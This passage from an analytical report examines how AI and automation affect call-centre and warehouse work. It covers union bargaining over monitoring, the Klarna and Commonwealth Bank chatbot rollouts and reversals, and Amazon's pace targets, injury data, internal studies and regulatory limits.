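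Language models may weaken an older protection, the "just cause" clause in many union contracts, which requires an employer to have a good reason for dismissing a worker. As Sean O'Brady explained to Isaacs (2026), in *Angry callers, complex calls*, a union could once answer a complaint about one bad call by pointing to poor training or a good record over the past year. A manager who wants to remove somebody can now search AI transcripts for every mistake that person has made. Arbitrators, who decide these disputes, often do not see that the employer has singled the worker out.

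A hypothetical example shows the size of the change. An agent who takes 40 calls a day for 225 days a year handles 9,000 calls. If 2% contain an error, a supervisor who listens to five calls a month would expect to catch about one error a year, while a review of every call could find all 180. The employer then has many more errors on file even though the agent's work is no worse, and the same review would find many errors by almost any colleague.

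A contract that bans certain uses of data may work better than one that requires only a good reason. O'Brady mentions an agreement that forbids using keyword searches to track calls. Requiring employers to compare an agent's errors with those of colleagues would also help, since arbitrators could then see whether the employer had scrutinised everyone equally.

*Contested Automation* (April 2026) draws on theories of workplace control and union power to analyse how unions resist the harm that algorithms and AI do to call-centre jobs. According to O'Brady's summary of his research, union power has declined, but unions still make a visible difference. They have won limits on digital monitoring and protection from arbitrary dismissal, and some contracts give agents who are about to lose their jobs the right to another position in the company.

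Home working has made some of this harder. Doellgast, O'Brady and Kim (2026), in *Spatial Control, Precarity, and Union Resistance in Digital Remote Work*, found that employers in the United States and Canada gained new leverage because agents liked working from home. Agents who feared losing that option were less willing to complain. Those at home also saw less of their colleagues and union representatives. Local unions resisted with uneven success.

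### Limiting the business model or changing it

Most of these terms restrict what an employer may do with information about workers. A few affect how the company makes money from them.

| Term | Example | What the employer can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Performance data only for groups of five or more | Deutsche Telekom | Set group targets and require scripts |
| No discipline for missing certain time targets | CWA contracts in telecoms and airlines | Record individuals and coach them |
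| Human decisions on important personnel matters | Deutsche Telekom | Give the decision-maker AI analysis that the agreements allow |
| Automation replaces subcontracting first | Deutsche Telekom | Reduce the total number of jobs |
| Guaranteed share of calls for the company's own centres | AT&T Mobility | Send the remaining calls to outsourcers |

The first three leave the business model mostly unchanged. A company can follow all of them and still compete on cost, train agents briefly and send difficult customers from one department to another, though it has fewer ways to get more work out of each agent. O'Brady describes North American call centres in roughly this way, with companies investing only enough to make the work possible and always looking for savings.

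Limits on data could still change the business model gradually. In the model of discretion and control, a ban on individual monitoring makes control less effective, so V_C falls. If managers cannot push agents to hurry by scoring each call, training and better information may be the best remaining ways to raise output. O'Brady says managers in Germany and Italy often accept team-only monitoring because it encourages professionalism and avoids some of the costs of unhealthy work. But a company could also respond with stricter scripts or move the work to an outsourcer without such an agreement.

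The main weakness of an agreement that deals only with monitoring is that the employer can still outsource the work. In the 2017 survey of CWA members, 67% said employers had used the possibility of layoffs to justify changes in management practices. A union may worry that it will lose the jobs altogether if it bargains too hard over software. Doellgast and colleagues argue that negotiation over AI works better when employers cannot easily escape it by replacing, outsourcing or dismissing their staff. They also stress workers' collective rights and solidarity with people outside the core workforce.

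The last two terms in the table address this problem. CWA District 6 (2020) reported that its agreement with AT&T Mobility guaranteed the company's own centres a percentage of nationwide calls and promised surplus customer-service staff a job offer. Deutsche Telekom's promises on subcontracting and retraining also commit it to keeping people longer. An employer that has to keep its agents has more reason to make them better at the job. These commitments change the business model, and they came from bargaining rather than from the companies' own calculations.

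This change may be possible only at some companies. Deutsche Telekom already had a secure, unionised workforce before it negotiated over AI, so its history may explain both its agreements and its willingness to keep them. Haipeter and colleagues think the company's business model, its tradition of cooperation and the works council's power all mattered, but they studied a single case and so cannot separate the effects of each.

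The protection can also harm outsourced agents. When a company automates subcontracted work first, these agents lose work so that direct employees can keep theirs. They usually have less power to object, partly because the company making the decision is their employer's client.

A South Korean dispute shows how outsourced agents can put pressure on the client company as well as on the contractors that employ them. In December 2023 KB Bank, which used about 1,000 agents at five contractors, announced that it would end two of the contracts, eliminating 240 jobs. The agents' union attributed the decision to a 30% fall in customer contacts after the bank adopted AI chatbots. It set up a protest tent in front of the bank and won support from politicians and the union of the bank's regular staff. KB Bank kept both contracts. The agents' union then began to campaign for financial rules that would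 make banks employ their call-centre workers directly.

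## Chatbots that replaced call-centre staff at Klarna and Commonwealth Bank

An employer can also use AI to answer customers without a human agent. Klarna, a Swedish buy-now-pay-later company, and Commonwealth Bank, Australia's largest bank, both did this. Both later admitted that they had got part of it wrong, but they still use their bots.

### Klarna's count of 700 agents

In February 2024 Klarna announced that its assistant, which ran on OpenAI's technology, had handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month, two-thirds of the company's customer-service chats. Klarna said this equalled the work of 700 full-time agents. It also said that customers were as satisfied as with human agents, made 25% fewer repeat inquiries and finished in under two minutes instead of 11. Fortune (2024) reported that Klarna expected the assistant to improve its finances by $40 million. The company had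 begun 2023 with steep losses and was reportedly preparing to sell shares to the public, so it had good reasons to look for savings and publicize them.

The figure of 700 is an estimate of work, though some later accounts, such as *Klarna zwolniła 700 pracowników* ("Klarna fired 700 workers") (Chum, 2026), treat it as a count of dismissals. The estimate depends heavily on assumptions. If agents work 160 hours a month and take one 11-minute chat at a time, 2.3 million chats would need more than 2,600 agents. For 700 to be enough, agents would have to handle almost four chats at once, or the assistant's chats would have to be of a kind that was much shorter than average even when human agents handled them. In the second case, some of the apparent fall from 11 minutes to two comes from comparing easy chats with all chats.

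The satisfaction figure has a similar problem. Suppose human agents scored 4.6 out of 5 on simple questions and 4.0 on hard ones. If a bot then takes all the simple questions and scores 4.0, it matches the agents, who now get only the hard ones, even though customers with simple questions are less satisfied than before. Klarna could have avoided this problem by randomly assigning similar questions to the bot or a person.

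Repeat inquiries are a better measure because they give some indication of whether the customer's problem was solved. But customers who give up don't come back either. One month is also a short period for a lender, because a wrong answer about a payment may not cause trouble until the next instalment is due.

### Two freelancers

By May 2025, Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, had told Bloomberg that cost had been "a too predominant evaluation factor" and that this had led to lower quality, according to PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service*. CX Dive reports that he also said customers should know there would always be a human if they wanted one.

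Klarna was outsourcing the work of a few thousand human agents, so it's unclear whether the low quality came from the bot, the outsourced service behind it, or both. Siemiatkowski's remark is also hard to reconcile with the 2024 figures, unless quality fell later or the averages hid poor service on difficult questions. Gergely Orosz, a technology writer who tested the bot, thought it was accurate but "underwhelming". According to Fortune (2025), he found that it recited documents and quickly passed him on to a person.

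Klarna's return to hiring people began with two freelance agents, in what Siemiatkowski called an "Uber type of setup". They could choose their schedules and work from anywhere in Sweden, and their pay started at 400 kronor (about $41), presumably an hour. He thought some of these agents could be Klarna's own customers, and hoped the arrangement would eventually replace the outsourced agents.

These terms combine features of the high road and the low road. Klarna's freelancers had far more freedom over their hours than the BT agents whose employer counted a minute's difference against them. But freelancers usually have little job security, and a company has less reason to train people who may log in for only a few hours a week. Choosing when to work also doesn't give an agent authority over decisions on the job, such as whether to waive a late fee.

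In August 2026, Chum said Klarna had learned that it needed experts for complicated cases. That leaves routine questions to the assistant and difficult ones to people, so Klarna has added humans to an automated service without going back to the old one. It is also extending AI elsewhere, and in November Klarna's *From returns to restaurant bookings* (2026) announced a waiting list for a separate personal assistant that finds and buys products for customers.

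### 45 jobs and 2,000 calls

Commonwealth Bank's voice bot went live in June 2025. It asked callers what they wanted and passed them to a specialist if necessary, according to iTnews' *CBA AI 'voice bot' deployment linked to review of 45 roles*. MPA's *CBA culls jobs for AI ahead of Productivity Roundtable* reports that it also identified customers and checked balances. The bank credited the bot with 2,000 fewer calls a week. In July the bank announced that it would cut 45 jobs from a call-centre workforce of about 3,000.

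That figure doesn't justify the cut. Commonwealth Bank counts a full-time role as 38 hours a week, so 45 full-time agents work 1,710 hours a week. To fill that time, 2,000 calls would have to last 51 minutes each, and calls about a balance are surely much shorter. The bot may also have saved time on the calls it passed on, or the bank may have had other reasons to think it was overstaffed, but the calls the bank said it had avoided could account for only a fraction of the jobs.

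The Finance Sector Union disputed the claim that work had fallen. In its *CBA backflips on customer service job cuts, admits they got it wrong*, members report that calls were increasing and that the bank was offering overtime and telling team leaders to answer the phones. The union said the bank repeatedly refused to be open about call volumes, and took the bank to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal.

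In August, before the next hearing, the bank withdrew the cuts and apologised. According to the union, managers admitted they had not properly considered that the rise in calls would continue for several months. In a statement quoted in HRD's *CBA reverses AI-triggered employee layoffs*, the bank said only that it had not considered "all relevant business considerations". It let the 45 people choose whether to stay, move to another job in the bank or leave.

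Both sides could have been right about the calls. The bot may have answered 2,000 a week that would otherwise have reached an agent, while the number of other calls grew by more than that. The bank would still have needed staff to answer those. The 45 jobs were 1.5% of the workforce, so a small increase in demand would have been enough to cancel the saving, even if the bot worked as well as the bank expected.

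### Who could have warned the managers

People at Commonwealth Bank could see the problem without understanding AI. Agents could see the call queue, team leaders were answering phones themselves, and someone had approved the overtime. The bank had this information before the redundancies, but it affected the decision only after the union took it to a tribunal.

Managers might have discounted a warning from agents because agents have an obvious interest in reporting that a bot has not reduced their work. The overtime records would have quickly shown whether the warning was right. So the most useful form of worker input would have been a right to see call volumes and staffing figures before the bank decided, more than a right to comment on the software.

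Klarna's outsourced agents were probably in a worse position to raise a warning. It would normally have had to go through a contractor that earned its money from the chats Klarna wanted to automate, and Klarna could easily have dismissed it as a sales pitch. Klarna could have cheaply asked a sample of agents directly which customers arrived angry or confused from the bot.

Commonwealth Bank has since changed how it talks about consultation. In an interview for The Sydney Morning Herald's *CBA Cuts 300 Jobs as It Prepares Workers for an AI-Driven Shift* (2026), its chief executive, Matt Comyn, said the bank had asked itself how to replace the traditional approach of engaging with employees only once a change affects their role. The bank's answer was a three-year, A$90 million programme to show staff which skills other jobs need, train them and let them try placements elsewhere in the business.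 Commonwealth Bank (2026) says it worked constructively with unions on this, and the Finance Sector Union also says, in *CBA cuts 300 jobs following $5 billion profit*, that the two worked closely together.

But on the day it announced the programme, the bank was cutting about 300 jobs. Capital Brief reports that the public learned of the cuts from the union. The bank said AI was not the reason for them.

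The formal procedures had not changed much either. Commonwealth Bank's *Our Approach to Adopting AI* (2025) promises regular staff surveys about AI, and consultation through "established" processes where AI changes people's roles. Managers can learn from a survey that agents dislike a bot, but agents can't use the survey to delay one. If consultation starts when roles change, it starts at the same point as it did in July 2025.

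A proposed agreement between the bank and the union might go further. The Finance Sector Union's *Enterprise Agreement 2026* lists an AI committee and a new provision on workforce change among its terms. The two sides had accepted these terms in principle before a staff vote. The committee will be much more useful if it gets operational data and meets before managers choose which jobs to cut.

Staff at Cbus, an Australian pension fund, already have a more definite commitment in their contract. The Finance Sector Union's *A gold standard* explains that the fund must consult them on any change that results from AI, and must allow five extra days if the change affects someone's role. That is enough time to produce overtime records, but not to find out whether a rise in calls will last.

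The bank has kept cutting jobs. The union counted more than 1,000 cuts in 2026 by September, according to Information Age's *Commonwealth Bank tech staff hit by fresh job cuts* (2026), while the bank said it had moved more than 500 of the people affected into other roles. Many of the jobs were in technology, but the bank attributes few of the cuts to AI. In one round of about 120 cuts, Henderson (2026) reports that automation directly affected six positions. A parliamentary committee called in the heads of the four largest banks in November, and job losses were likely to take up much of the two-day hearing, according to The Queenslander's *Bank bosses face inquiry over AI and offshore job cuts* (2026).

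### The calls that are left

When it introduced the voice bot, Commonwealth Bank said that automating simple queries would let its staff concentrate on those that need "empathy and experience". This could make the job better, but it also makes the old targets for average call time wrong. In a made-up example, an agent takes 20 simple calls of three minutes and 10 hard calls of 12 minutes, an average of six minutes per call. If a bot takes all the simple calls, the average rises to 12 minutes, and agents held to a six-minute target will miss it even though they work as fast as before.

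The agent can also now fit 15 hard calls into the same three hours instead of 10, with no easy ones in between to recover. The Sydney Morning Herald reports that in the union's survey of 1,700 Commonwealth Bank employees, 74% said their workload had grown over the past year and half said they had considered leaving. But the survey covered staff across the bank, so bots may have had little to do with these results.

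In the earlier model of discretion and control, handing the simple calls to a chatbot ought to favour discretion, because agents' judgement becomes worth more. Agents probably also cost more to replace, because beginners can no longer learn on the easy questions. The employer therefore has more reason to pay and trust the agents it keeps, but only if solving hard problems makes it money. A company that sees hard calls as a cost can give the remaining agents a script and a time limit, or send those calls to an outsourcer.

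Commonwealth Bank seems to make this distinction between its own customers. In its business bank, an assistant called Compass AI had answered more than 500,000 questions from bankers, who still dealt with the client. Household customers with simple questions dealt with a bot instead. This resembles Rosemary Batt's finding from around 2000 that companies give their large business customers more skilled agents. But Microsoft, which supplies some of the bank's technology, says the bank's frontline specialists can also use an AI agent to find answers and policies, so the division isn't complete.

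### Where automation lasted

Commonwealth Bank itself provides the best counter-example to its reversal. In May 2026, its messaging service resolved about 84.6% of self-service interactions without the customer having to leave the channel, a figure also given in iTnews' *CBA to take AI orchestration agent beyond its retail bank*. The bank plans to use the system more widely, possibly extending it to voice bots. Earlier, Commonwealth Bank (2024) reported that AI messaging in its app had helped to cut call-centre waiting times by 40% in a year.

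The 84.6% figure excludes customers who phoned directly, and its meaning depends on whether the bank counts queries that customers gave up on as resolved. Even so, it would be odd to conclude from the 45 jobs that the bank's customers won't accept automation.

L'Oréal, the cosmetics company, automated a different part of the work. Issuing a discount code used to take an adviser about 15 screens and 10 minutes, and now the adviser types a prompt. *L’Oréal Cuts Customer Service Time 64% With AI* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that cases take 64% less time. Much of the saving comes from removing clicks that neither advisers nor customers would want to keep, though shoppers at two of its brands can also track orders through AI.

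Language models have improved a great deal since 2025, so any poor answers Klarna's assistant gave to complicated questions in 2024 are weak evidence of what a bot can answer now. The Commonwealth Bank case is still more relevant, because the bank wrongly forecast demand. A better bot will take more calls, but managers can still confuse the calls it takes with the calls that remain, and they may cut far more than 45 jobs because of one forecast. ITPro, which lists the bank among several companies that have dropped plans to automate support, suggests waiting a few months before starting redundancies.

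Waiting need not cost much, because people leave call centres anyway. Even if only 10% of Commonwealth Bank's 3,000 agents left each year, the bank could have cut 45 jobs in about eight weeks by not replacing them, and started replacing them again if call volumes stayed high. It also had about 220 open frontline roles in retail banking at the time. Klarna paused hiring for more than a year. But this gentler method can leave workers with no dismissal to challenge, so the employer doesn't have to show a tribunal how many calls are coming in.

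## Pace, robots and injuries in warehouses

Most warehouse robots still need a person beside them. At Amazon, robots carry tall sets of shelves to a worker, who adds or removes items. The robots have replaced much of the walking, and software measures how fast the worker handles the items.

The most detailed public account of this system is the US Senate HELP Committee's *The “Injury-Productivity Trade-off”* (2024), written by the committee's majority staff under Senator Bernie Sanders. Amazon then employed more than 740,000 people in over 1,000 American warehouses. The staff interviewed 135 current and former workers who had chosen to come forward, so the interviews can't show how common a problem is. Amazon's internal documents are better evidence, although the company handed over only 285 of them and no emails.

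### How Amazon sets the pace

Amazon's software records who handled an item and when each time it is scanned. From these scans it works out how many items a worker handles per hour, which Amazon calls the rate, and the average number of seconds between scans, or takt time. Workers in robotic warehouses told the committee that managers expected up to 350 items an hour from people putting stock away and up to 450 from people picking orders. Some packers who fed small items into a heat-sealing machine had to pack 600 an hour, which is one every six seconds, or 5,400 in a ten-hour shift with an hour of breaks.

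When a pace target is an average, workers have to make up for every pause by working faster. One worker had to average 13 seconds between scans over the whole shift, including toilet trips and time lost to broken machines. At that pace he would scan about 277 items an hour. If he left for five minutes, he would need to scan one every 12 seconds for the rest of the hour to catch up.

Amazon's software also adds up the time a worker spends not scanning items, unless it recognises a reason for the gap. In December 2023, an employee in a million-square-foot warehouse had 48 minutes of this "unknown idle time" and explained that they had needed the toilet several times. The manager excused 14 minutes for walking there and back and gave the employee a written warning for the other 34. Further warnings can lead to dismissal.

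For speed, Amazon compares people who do the same job in the same building, and it may discipline the slowest 5%. It told the committee that it rarely dismisses anyone this way. In its published reply to the report, Amazon says its expectations are reasonable because they reflect what the staff at a site actually achieve in a given week. But a ranking always puts someone in the slowest 5%, however fast the whole group works. If people speed up to avoid being there, next week's expectation can rise too. (In 2020 the software flagged only people who were also below half the expected rate, which would have spared many of them. It is unclear whether Amazon kept that condition.)

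Supervisors have limited discretion as well. At several sites, software listed the checks they had to do on slow workers each day, and one form included a question about whether the worker took less than a second to read the screen. But managers can excuse idle time and, according to workers, record slow periods so that these do not count against anyone's rate.

Discipline for low speed also varies by season. Amazon's own chart for 2019 shows write-ups falling sharply from mid-August until the end of the year, then jumping in the first week of January. If the pace were simply what the work requires, managers would enforce it most strictly during the peak before Christmas. Some workers told the committee that Amazon uses discipline to cut staff once the peak is over, and the chart is consistent with that. Amazon says it pauses some kinds of warning during the holiday peak.

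### Fast delivery and short jobs

Amazon delivered seven billion items on the same or the next day in 2023, and the committee treats this speed as the core of the company's business model. Fast delivery doesn't necessarily require fast pickers, though. In its reply, Amazon attributes its delivery speed to storing products closer to customers, and a warehouse could also ship more by hiring more people to work at a gentler pace. Faster picking mainly reduces the labour cost of each item, and managers at one site tracked this "cost per unit" every day in a spreadsheet. The pace therefore follows from Amazon's attempt to deliver both quickly and cheaply.

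The jobs are quick to learn. Speed-related discipline can begin after 160 hours, or 16 ten-hour shifts. Workers also leave quickly. In June 2021 Jodi Kantor, Karen Weise and Grace Ashford reported in The New York Times that even before the pandemic Amazon was losing about 3% of its hourly staff every week, or roughly 150% a year.

High turnover can be expensive even when each replacement is cheap. In a hypothetical example, if replacing a picker costs $3,000, annual turnover of 150% costs $4,500 per job per year. An employer that accepts this cost must either gain something from the turnover or find it hard to prevent.

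Amazon seems to have partly wanted high turnover. David Niekerk, a former vice-president who helped design its warehouse personnel system, told the Times that the founder, Jeff Bezos, did not want hourly workers to stay long because he expected them to become less motivated. Guaranteed pay rises stopped after three years. This is one former executive's account of decisions made long ago, but evidence of why an employer chose its approach is rare. Amazon expected this turnover before it had most of its robots.

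In September 2025 Amazon said that average pay for its American warehouse and transport staff would rise above $23 an hour, more than three times the federal minimum wage. In pay, Amazon is therefore more like Ford after the five-dollar day than a typical low-road employer, but its wages have not kept people in the job. Workers told the committee that Amazon gives no bonus or promotion for beating the rate, whereas at Taylor's steelworks the labourer who loaded more iron earned 60% more.

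Some Amazon sites held contests for snacks or vending-machine coins, although company policy bans prizes for speed. Many workstations also have games that progress as the worker scans. Amazon says these are voluntary and make the work more engaging. But one supervisor had to complete a form that required her to check that the games screen was on. According to the form, players became 20% more productive over time.

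### What the injury figures show

American employers must record injuries that need more than first aid. Amazon's warehouses recorded 6.54 such injuries per 100 full-time workers in 2023, compared with 4.8 across all warehouses. The committee calculated that Amazon's rate had been nearly double the rate at all other companies' warehouses in each year since 2017.

Amazon prefers to compare itself with warehouses that have at least 1,000 employees, where the rate was 5.4. It says its own warehouses in this group average 1,400 employees. But Amazon runs 168 of the country's 255 warehouses with at least 1,000 employees and employs nearly 80% of their workers, so most of the comparison group is Amazon itself. Its rate was still about a fifth higher than the group's.

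The two sides also disagree about the trend in injuries. Amazon says that its injury rate fell by 28% between 2019 and 2023, and that injuries serious enough to make someone miss a day's work fell by 75%. The committee replies that 2019 was unusually bad, with a rate 24% above that of 2017. Amazon argues that speed can't be causing injuries if deliveries got faster while injuries fell. But Amazon also says that deliveries got faster because goods were closer to customers, so delivery times are weak evidence of how fast the pickers were working.

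Official records also miss harm that workers deal with on their own. *Half of Amazon's warehouse workers are injured after just 3 years* (Day, 2023) reports a survey in which more than two-thirds of Amazon's American warehouse workers said they had taken unpaid time off to recover from pain or exhaustion caused by the job. An employer that doesn't pay for those days has little financial reason to reduce them.

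### Fewer severe injuries, more strains

Robots change the kind of injury as well as the number. George Mason University's *Warehouse automation hasn't made workers safer* (2025) reports that robotic Amazon warehouses had 40% fewer severe injuries and 77% more non-severe ones than conventional Amazon warehouses. Gordon Burtch, Brad Greenwood and Kiron Ravindran made the comparison using data from more than 140 sites between 2016 and 2020, according to SuchScience's *Warehouse Robots Cut Serious Injuries but Drive up Minor Ones, Study Finds*. They counted an injury as severe if the worker missed work, as after a bad fall or a broken bone. Non-severe injuries, such as sprains and repetitive strain, often led to lighter duties instead.

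Whether robots increase injuries overall depends on the original mix of severe and lesser injuries. If a conventional warehouse had 50 of each, the same percentage changes would leave a robotic one with 30 severe injuries and about 89 lesser ones, a total of 119 instead of 100. The total would fall only if severe injuries originally made up about two-thirds or more of all injuries.

The robots plausibly caused both changes. They do much of the heavy moving, and pickers no longer walk miles each day. But walking also gave pickers' arms and backs a break between items. Carrier Management (2020) cites an investigation by Reveal, a news organisation, which found that workers in traditional warehouses had to scan about 100 items an hour, while those in robotic ones had to scan as many as 400. At those rates, the time per item falls from 36 seconds to as little as nine, and the number of reaches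 in nine working hours rises from 900 to up to 3,600.

Burtch and his colleagues analysed thousands of online posts by warehouse workers. Those who worked alongside robots found the job less exhausting than in older buildings but more repetitive, and some said they had to pick items two to three times as fast.

The comparison is within one company, so differences in corporate policy are less of a problem than usual, but the buildings still differ. Amazon uses robots mainly where it stores smaller goods, which may explain some of the fall in severe injuries. The size of the goods can't so easily explain why lesser injuries at robotic sites rose further around Prime Day and the winter holidays, when the workload was heavier but the buildings were the same.

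A bigger difficulty is that the employer has some influence over whether an injury counts as severe. If a company gives someone with a bad back a week of light duties, that person misses no work and the injury counts as non-severe. More use of light duties could also explain part of the 75% fall in Amazon's lost-time injuries, alongside real improvements in safety.

Different definitions of a serious injury also help explain why the findings seem to conflict. OnLabor cites a report by the Strategic Organizing Center, a coalition of unions, which found 7.9 serious injuries per 100 workers at Amazon's robotic sites in 2019, 54% more than at its other sites. The coalition counted injuries that led to light duties as serious, so its figure includes many that Burtch and his colleagues would call non-severe. Amazon says that in 2022 its robotic sites had lower rates of both recordable and lost-time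 injuries. That could mean the newer systems are safer, but comparing averages doesn't account for differences in what the buildings store.

Software can also make the work safer without giving workers more discretion. Amazon says its algorithms now direct people to shelves between mid-thigh and shoulder height, and that this reduced the cumulative force on the lower back by an average of 5% and on the shoulder by 7%. Workers probably wouldn't want to choose the shelf themselves in this case.

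### Amazon's studies of its own pace

At the start of the pandemic in 2020, Amazon stopped disciplining workers for being slow and, for about two months, allowed unlimited unpaid time off. Injuries fell by 40% from 2019 levels. An internal team called Project Soteria analyzed 28 weeks of data on about 423,000 employees and concluded that both changes had helped reduce injuries.

The team wanted Amazon to keep the pause on speed-related discipline. Leaders refused and asked for safety ideas that wouldn't lower productivity or delay deliveries. When discipline resumed that October, Amazon applied it to the slowest 3% instead of 5%, but later went back to 5%.

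The pandemic changed so many things at once that nobody can be sure how much these policies mattered. Soteria also found that, at some sites, a worker's risk of injury doubled after a first write-up for low speed, which the team attributed to stress and fear of dismissal. But workers who are already in pain slow down and get written up for it, so in some cases the injury may have come first.

The same problem affects the study that Amazon uses to dismiss Soteria. In 2022 a second internal team, Core AI, found that people who averaged 250 items an hour had just over half the injury rate of people who averaged 100. The team suggested that some workers were both slower and frailer. It acknowledged that it couldn't follow individuals over time and that some slow workers might already have been injured. It also had no data on workers' targets.

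The dispute centres on those targets. Comparing pickers with each other doesn't show whether asking each of them for another 50 items an hour makes them more likely to get hurt, because a skilled picker may well be both faster and safer than a clumsy one.

An experiment could have answered this, and Soteria had proposed something close to one. Robots would have waited 10 to 15 seconds before bringing the next set of shelves, which would have slowed everyone at the station, skilled or not. Core AI advised against the trial, and Amazon did not run it. The proposal also shows that Amazon can set the pace, because it can change how long the robots wait.

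A third team, Project Elderwand, tried to calculate how many items pickers could handle in a shift without putting their backs at risk. It set the limit at 1,940 items in a ten-hour shift, or about 216 per working hour. The average picker was handling 2,398 items a shift, and the number could exceed 3,000 at some sites. The team estimated that enforcing the limit would reduce the risk of muscle and joint injuries by 19.1%.

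That estimate looks too precise. Going from 2,398 items to 1,940 is itself a cut of 19.1%, so the team seems to have assumed that injury risk falls in exact proportion to the number of items. Elsewhere the team estimated that each extra 100 items raises the risk by only 0.7 to 0.9%, so the same cut would reduce it by about 3 or 4%. That would make the case for a limit much weaker, though even a 3% reduction would prevent many injuries across hundreds of thousands of workers.

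Amazon tested software meant to enforce the limit by making fast workers take breaks, and says the trial showed that this was ineffective. An Amazon witness testified that the software failed for technical reasons and could not hold people to the limit. That is a good reason to reject the software, but it doesn't show whether picking fewer items would have prevented injuries.

The most encouraging result came from a 2021 trial of job rotation at a warehouse in Washington state. Pickers spent at least a quarter of each shift on another task, and muscle and joint injuries fell by half. Their average speed dropped from 300 items an hour to 260 at first, but by the end it was higher than before the trial. The trial covered only one site for three months, so luck could explain much of the result. If it held up elsewhere, Amazon could have reduced injuries without losing output. The company has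 since introduced some job rotation, but the committee found no evidence that this came from the trial, and some workers said they rotated only between the most strenuous jobs.

A judge in Washington state heard six weeks of evidence on the pace of work at Amazon, including criticism of Soteria. The judge cancelled the state's safety citations, ruling that regulators had not proved the pace was hazardous. Amazon says an appeal did not overturn the decision. The ruling seriously weakens the committee's argument, though it does not establish that the pace was safe.

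Amazon workers can report hazards and suggest improvements through an app, and the company says it acted on more than 200,000 comments from it in 2023. But one employee responsible for preventing injuries told the committee that when he brought up the pace of work, managers laughed and said it "is what it is". Similarly, the annotators in Bell's study did not feel free to suggest changing the work, although their employer welcomed comments on the tool.

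### French and American limits on monitoring

France's data protection regulator, the CNIL, fined Amazon's French warehouse company €32 million in December 2023 over its monitoring of workers. Brussels Signal (2024) reports that the CNIL objected to measures of scanning speed and idle time, and to keeping all of the data on every worker for 31 days.

Amazon appealed, and in December 2025 France's highest administrative court cut the fine to €15 million. According to PPC Land, the court allowed all three disputed measures. The first warns about working too fast by flagging scans less than 1.25 seconds apart, which the court accepted as a way to catch mistakes. The second records when a scanner has been idle for more than ten minutes, and the third covers the minutes just before and after a break. The court ruled against Amazon on keeping the data for 31 days, because the company could not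 show that it needed all of it for that long.

Because of the ten-minute threshold, the French measure would record no idle time for a worker who makes six eight-minute trips to the toilet. Under the American system, these trips can add up to 48 minutes of idle time. But the system the court approved already had this threshold, and the court did not make Amazon slow down. After the inspections in November 2019, workers waited six years to learn which measures were legal.

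German law has not prevented Amazon from closely measuring its workers' performance either. In 2023 a court in Hanover let the company keep collecting performance data continuously at its warehouse in Winsen, near Hamburg, after the regional data protection authority had tried to stop it.

By December 2024, four American states had regulated the pace more directly, passing laws that require warehouse employers to tell workers about any quotas and the penalties for missing them. California's law, in force since 2022, also bans quotas that prevent people from taking breaks, using the toilet or following safety rules. In June 2024 the state's labour commissioner fined Amazon $5.9 million, or $100 for each of about 59,000 violations, for failing to give workers at two warehouses written notice of their quotas.

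Amazon denied having "fixed quotas" and appealed. This is partly true, because discipline depends on how a worker compares with colleagues that week. But workers showed the committee a whiteboard with expected rates of 250 and 600, and a manager's form under which workers were expected to know their target. A purely relative system would in some ways be worse for workers than a fixed quota, since nobody could tell them at the start of a shift how many items they had to handle to avoid discipline. A disclosure law only helps if it covers rankings as well as fixed quotas.

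A proposed federal law, the Warehouse Worker Protection Act, would go further. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2024), one of its sponsors, says it would ban dangerous speed quotas as well as require disclosure. According to the committee, it would also make the federal safety agency set a standard for preventing muscle and joint injuries. The standard could be the most useful part, because an employer can comply with a disclosure rule without changing the rate.

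### Plans for fewer workers

Amazon may eventually need far fewer warehouse workers. One interviewee told the committee that the company had planned to automate its warehouses by 2025, which did not happen. In October 2025 Karen Weise reported in The New York Times on internal documents with more specific plans. Amazon's robotics team expected automation to let the company avoid hiring more than 160,000 people in the United States by 2027, saving about 30 cents on each item. By 2033, the team expected that number to exceed 600,000. Its ultimate goal was to automate three-quarters of operations. Amazon said the documents were incomplete and did not represent its overall hiring strategy.

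These plans concern people Amazon would otherwise have hired as its sales grow. High turnover makes this easy, since a company that replaces its staff more than once a year can shrink its workforce within months without dismissing anyone.

The plans may also weaken the case for improving the current jobs. A new workstation or a longer training course pays for itself over several years, so a manager who expects a robot to take over the task sooner has less reason to buy it. But a more automated warehouse needs more technicians, whom Amazon can't train in 16 shifts. In the model of discretion and control, Amazon would have more reason to give them discretion because they cost more to replace, so the same building could end up with two quite different kinds of job.

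### Warehouses outside Amazon

Walmart's warehouses had 2.5 serious injuries per 100 workers in 2020, against 5.9 at Amazon's, according to a Washington Post analysis cited by OnLabor. This fits poorly with a simple version of the business-model claim. Walmart competes on low prices and has long opposed unions, so a union or a high-road strategy is unlikely to explain the gap. A plausible explanation is that much of Walmart's warehouse network sends cases and pallets to shops, while Amazon's pickers handle single items for individual customers. The type of goods and customers may therefore affect warehouse jobs as much as the employer's generosity does.

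Injury rates also vary widely among Amazon's own warehouses, even though they share one corporate strategy. One in Spokane, Washington, recorded 27 injuries per 100 workers in 2023, more than four times the company's average, while nearly a third of Amazon's sites were no worse than the industry average. The type of building probably explains some of this variation, and local managers may explain some too. In 2022, another internal Amazon analysis found a strong correlation between productivity and injuries at robotic sites that handle small items, but a weak one or none at several other types of site.

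Tight control does not seem to require outsourcing. Schwartz, writing for OnLabor, argues that companies that outsource work but still want to direct it create demand for software to monitor workers remotely. That fits an outsourced call centre well, but Amazon employs its warehouse staff directly and measures them just as closely.

Schwartz also describes a different kind of robot, a "lead me" cart that travels with the picker, directs each task and sets the pace. Pickers who use these carts still walk, unlike those in Amazon's system. They move in more varied ways than workers at a fixed station, but may have no more say over what to do next.

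Researchers disagree about how collaborative robots, which work alongside people instead of on their own, affect jobs. Critics expect them to reduce autonomy and allow more intrusive control, while supporters expect them to take over unpleasant tasks and give workers more command of their jobs. In *Unfulfilled*, Kowalski (2025) studied workers' experiences with these robots in e-commerce warehouses. The subtitle refers to "the persistence of tough jobs", which suggests that supporters have promised too much and that critics may be wrong to blame the robots for conditions that existed before them.

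LogisticsCorp is the clearest case here of workers' representatives shaping a warehouse system. Works councils there negotiated the terms for motion sensors, and their agreement restricted the use of data but did not limit the pace of work. A picker was therefore much better protected from a warning like the one over the 48 minutes, but not necessarily from having to make 3,000 reaches a day.

None of these warehouses combines advanced automation with much discretion for workers. Trying it would not be technically hard. Amazon's robots could wait until the picker asked for the next set of shelves, and the company could keep a daily target while leaving the timing to the worker. Someone with a sore shoulder could then slow down for an hour and catch up later, or swap stations with a colleague. Comparing injuries and output at these stations with those at similar stations run the usual way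 would show how that discretion affects both.

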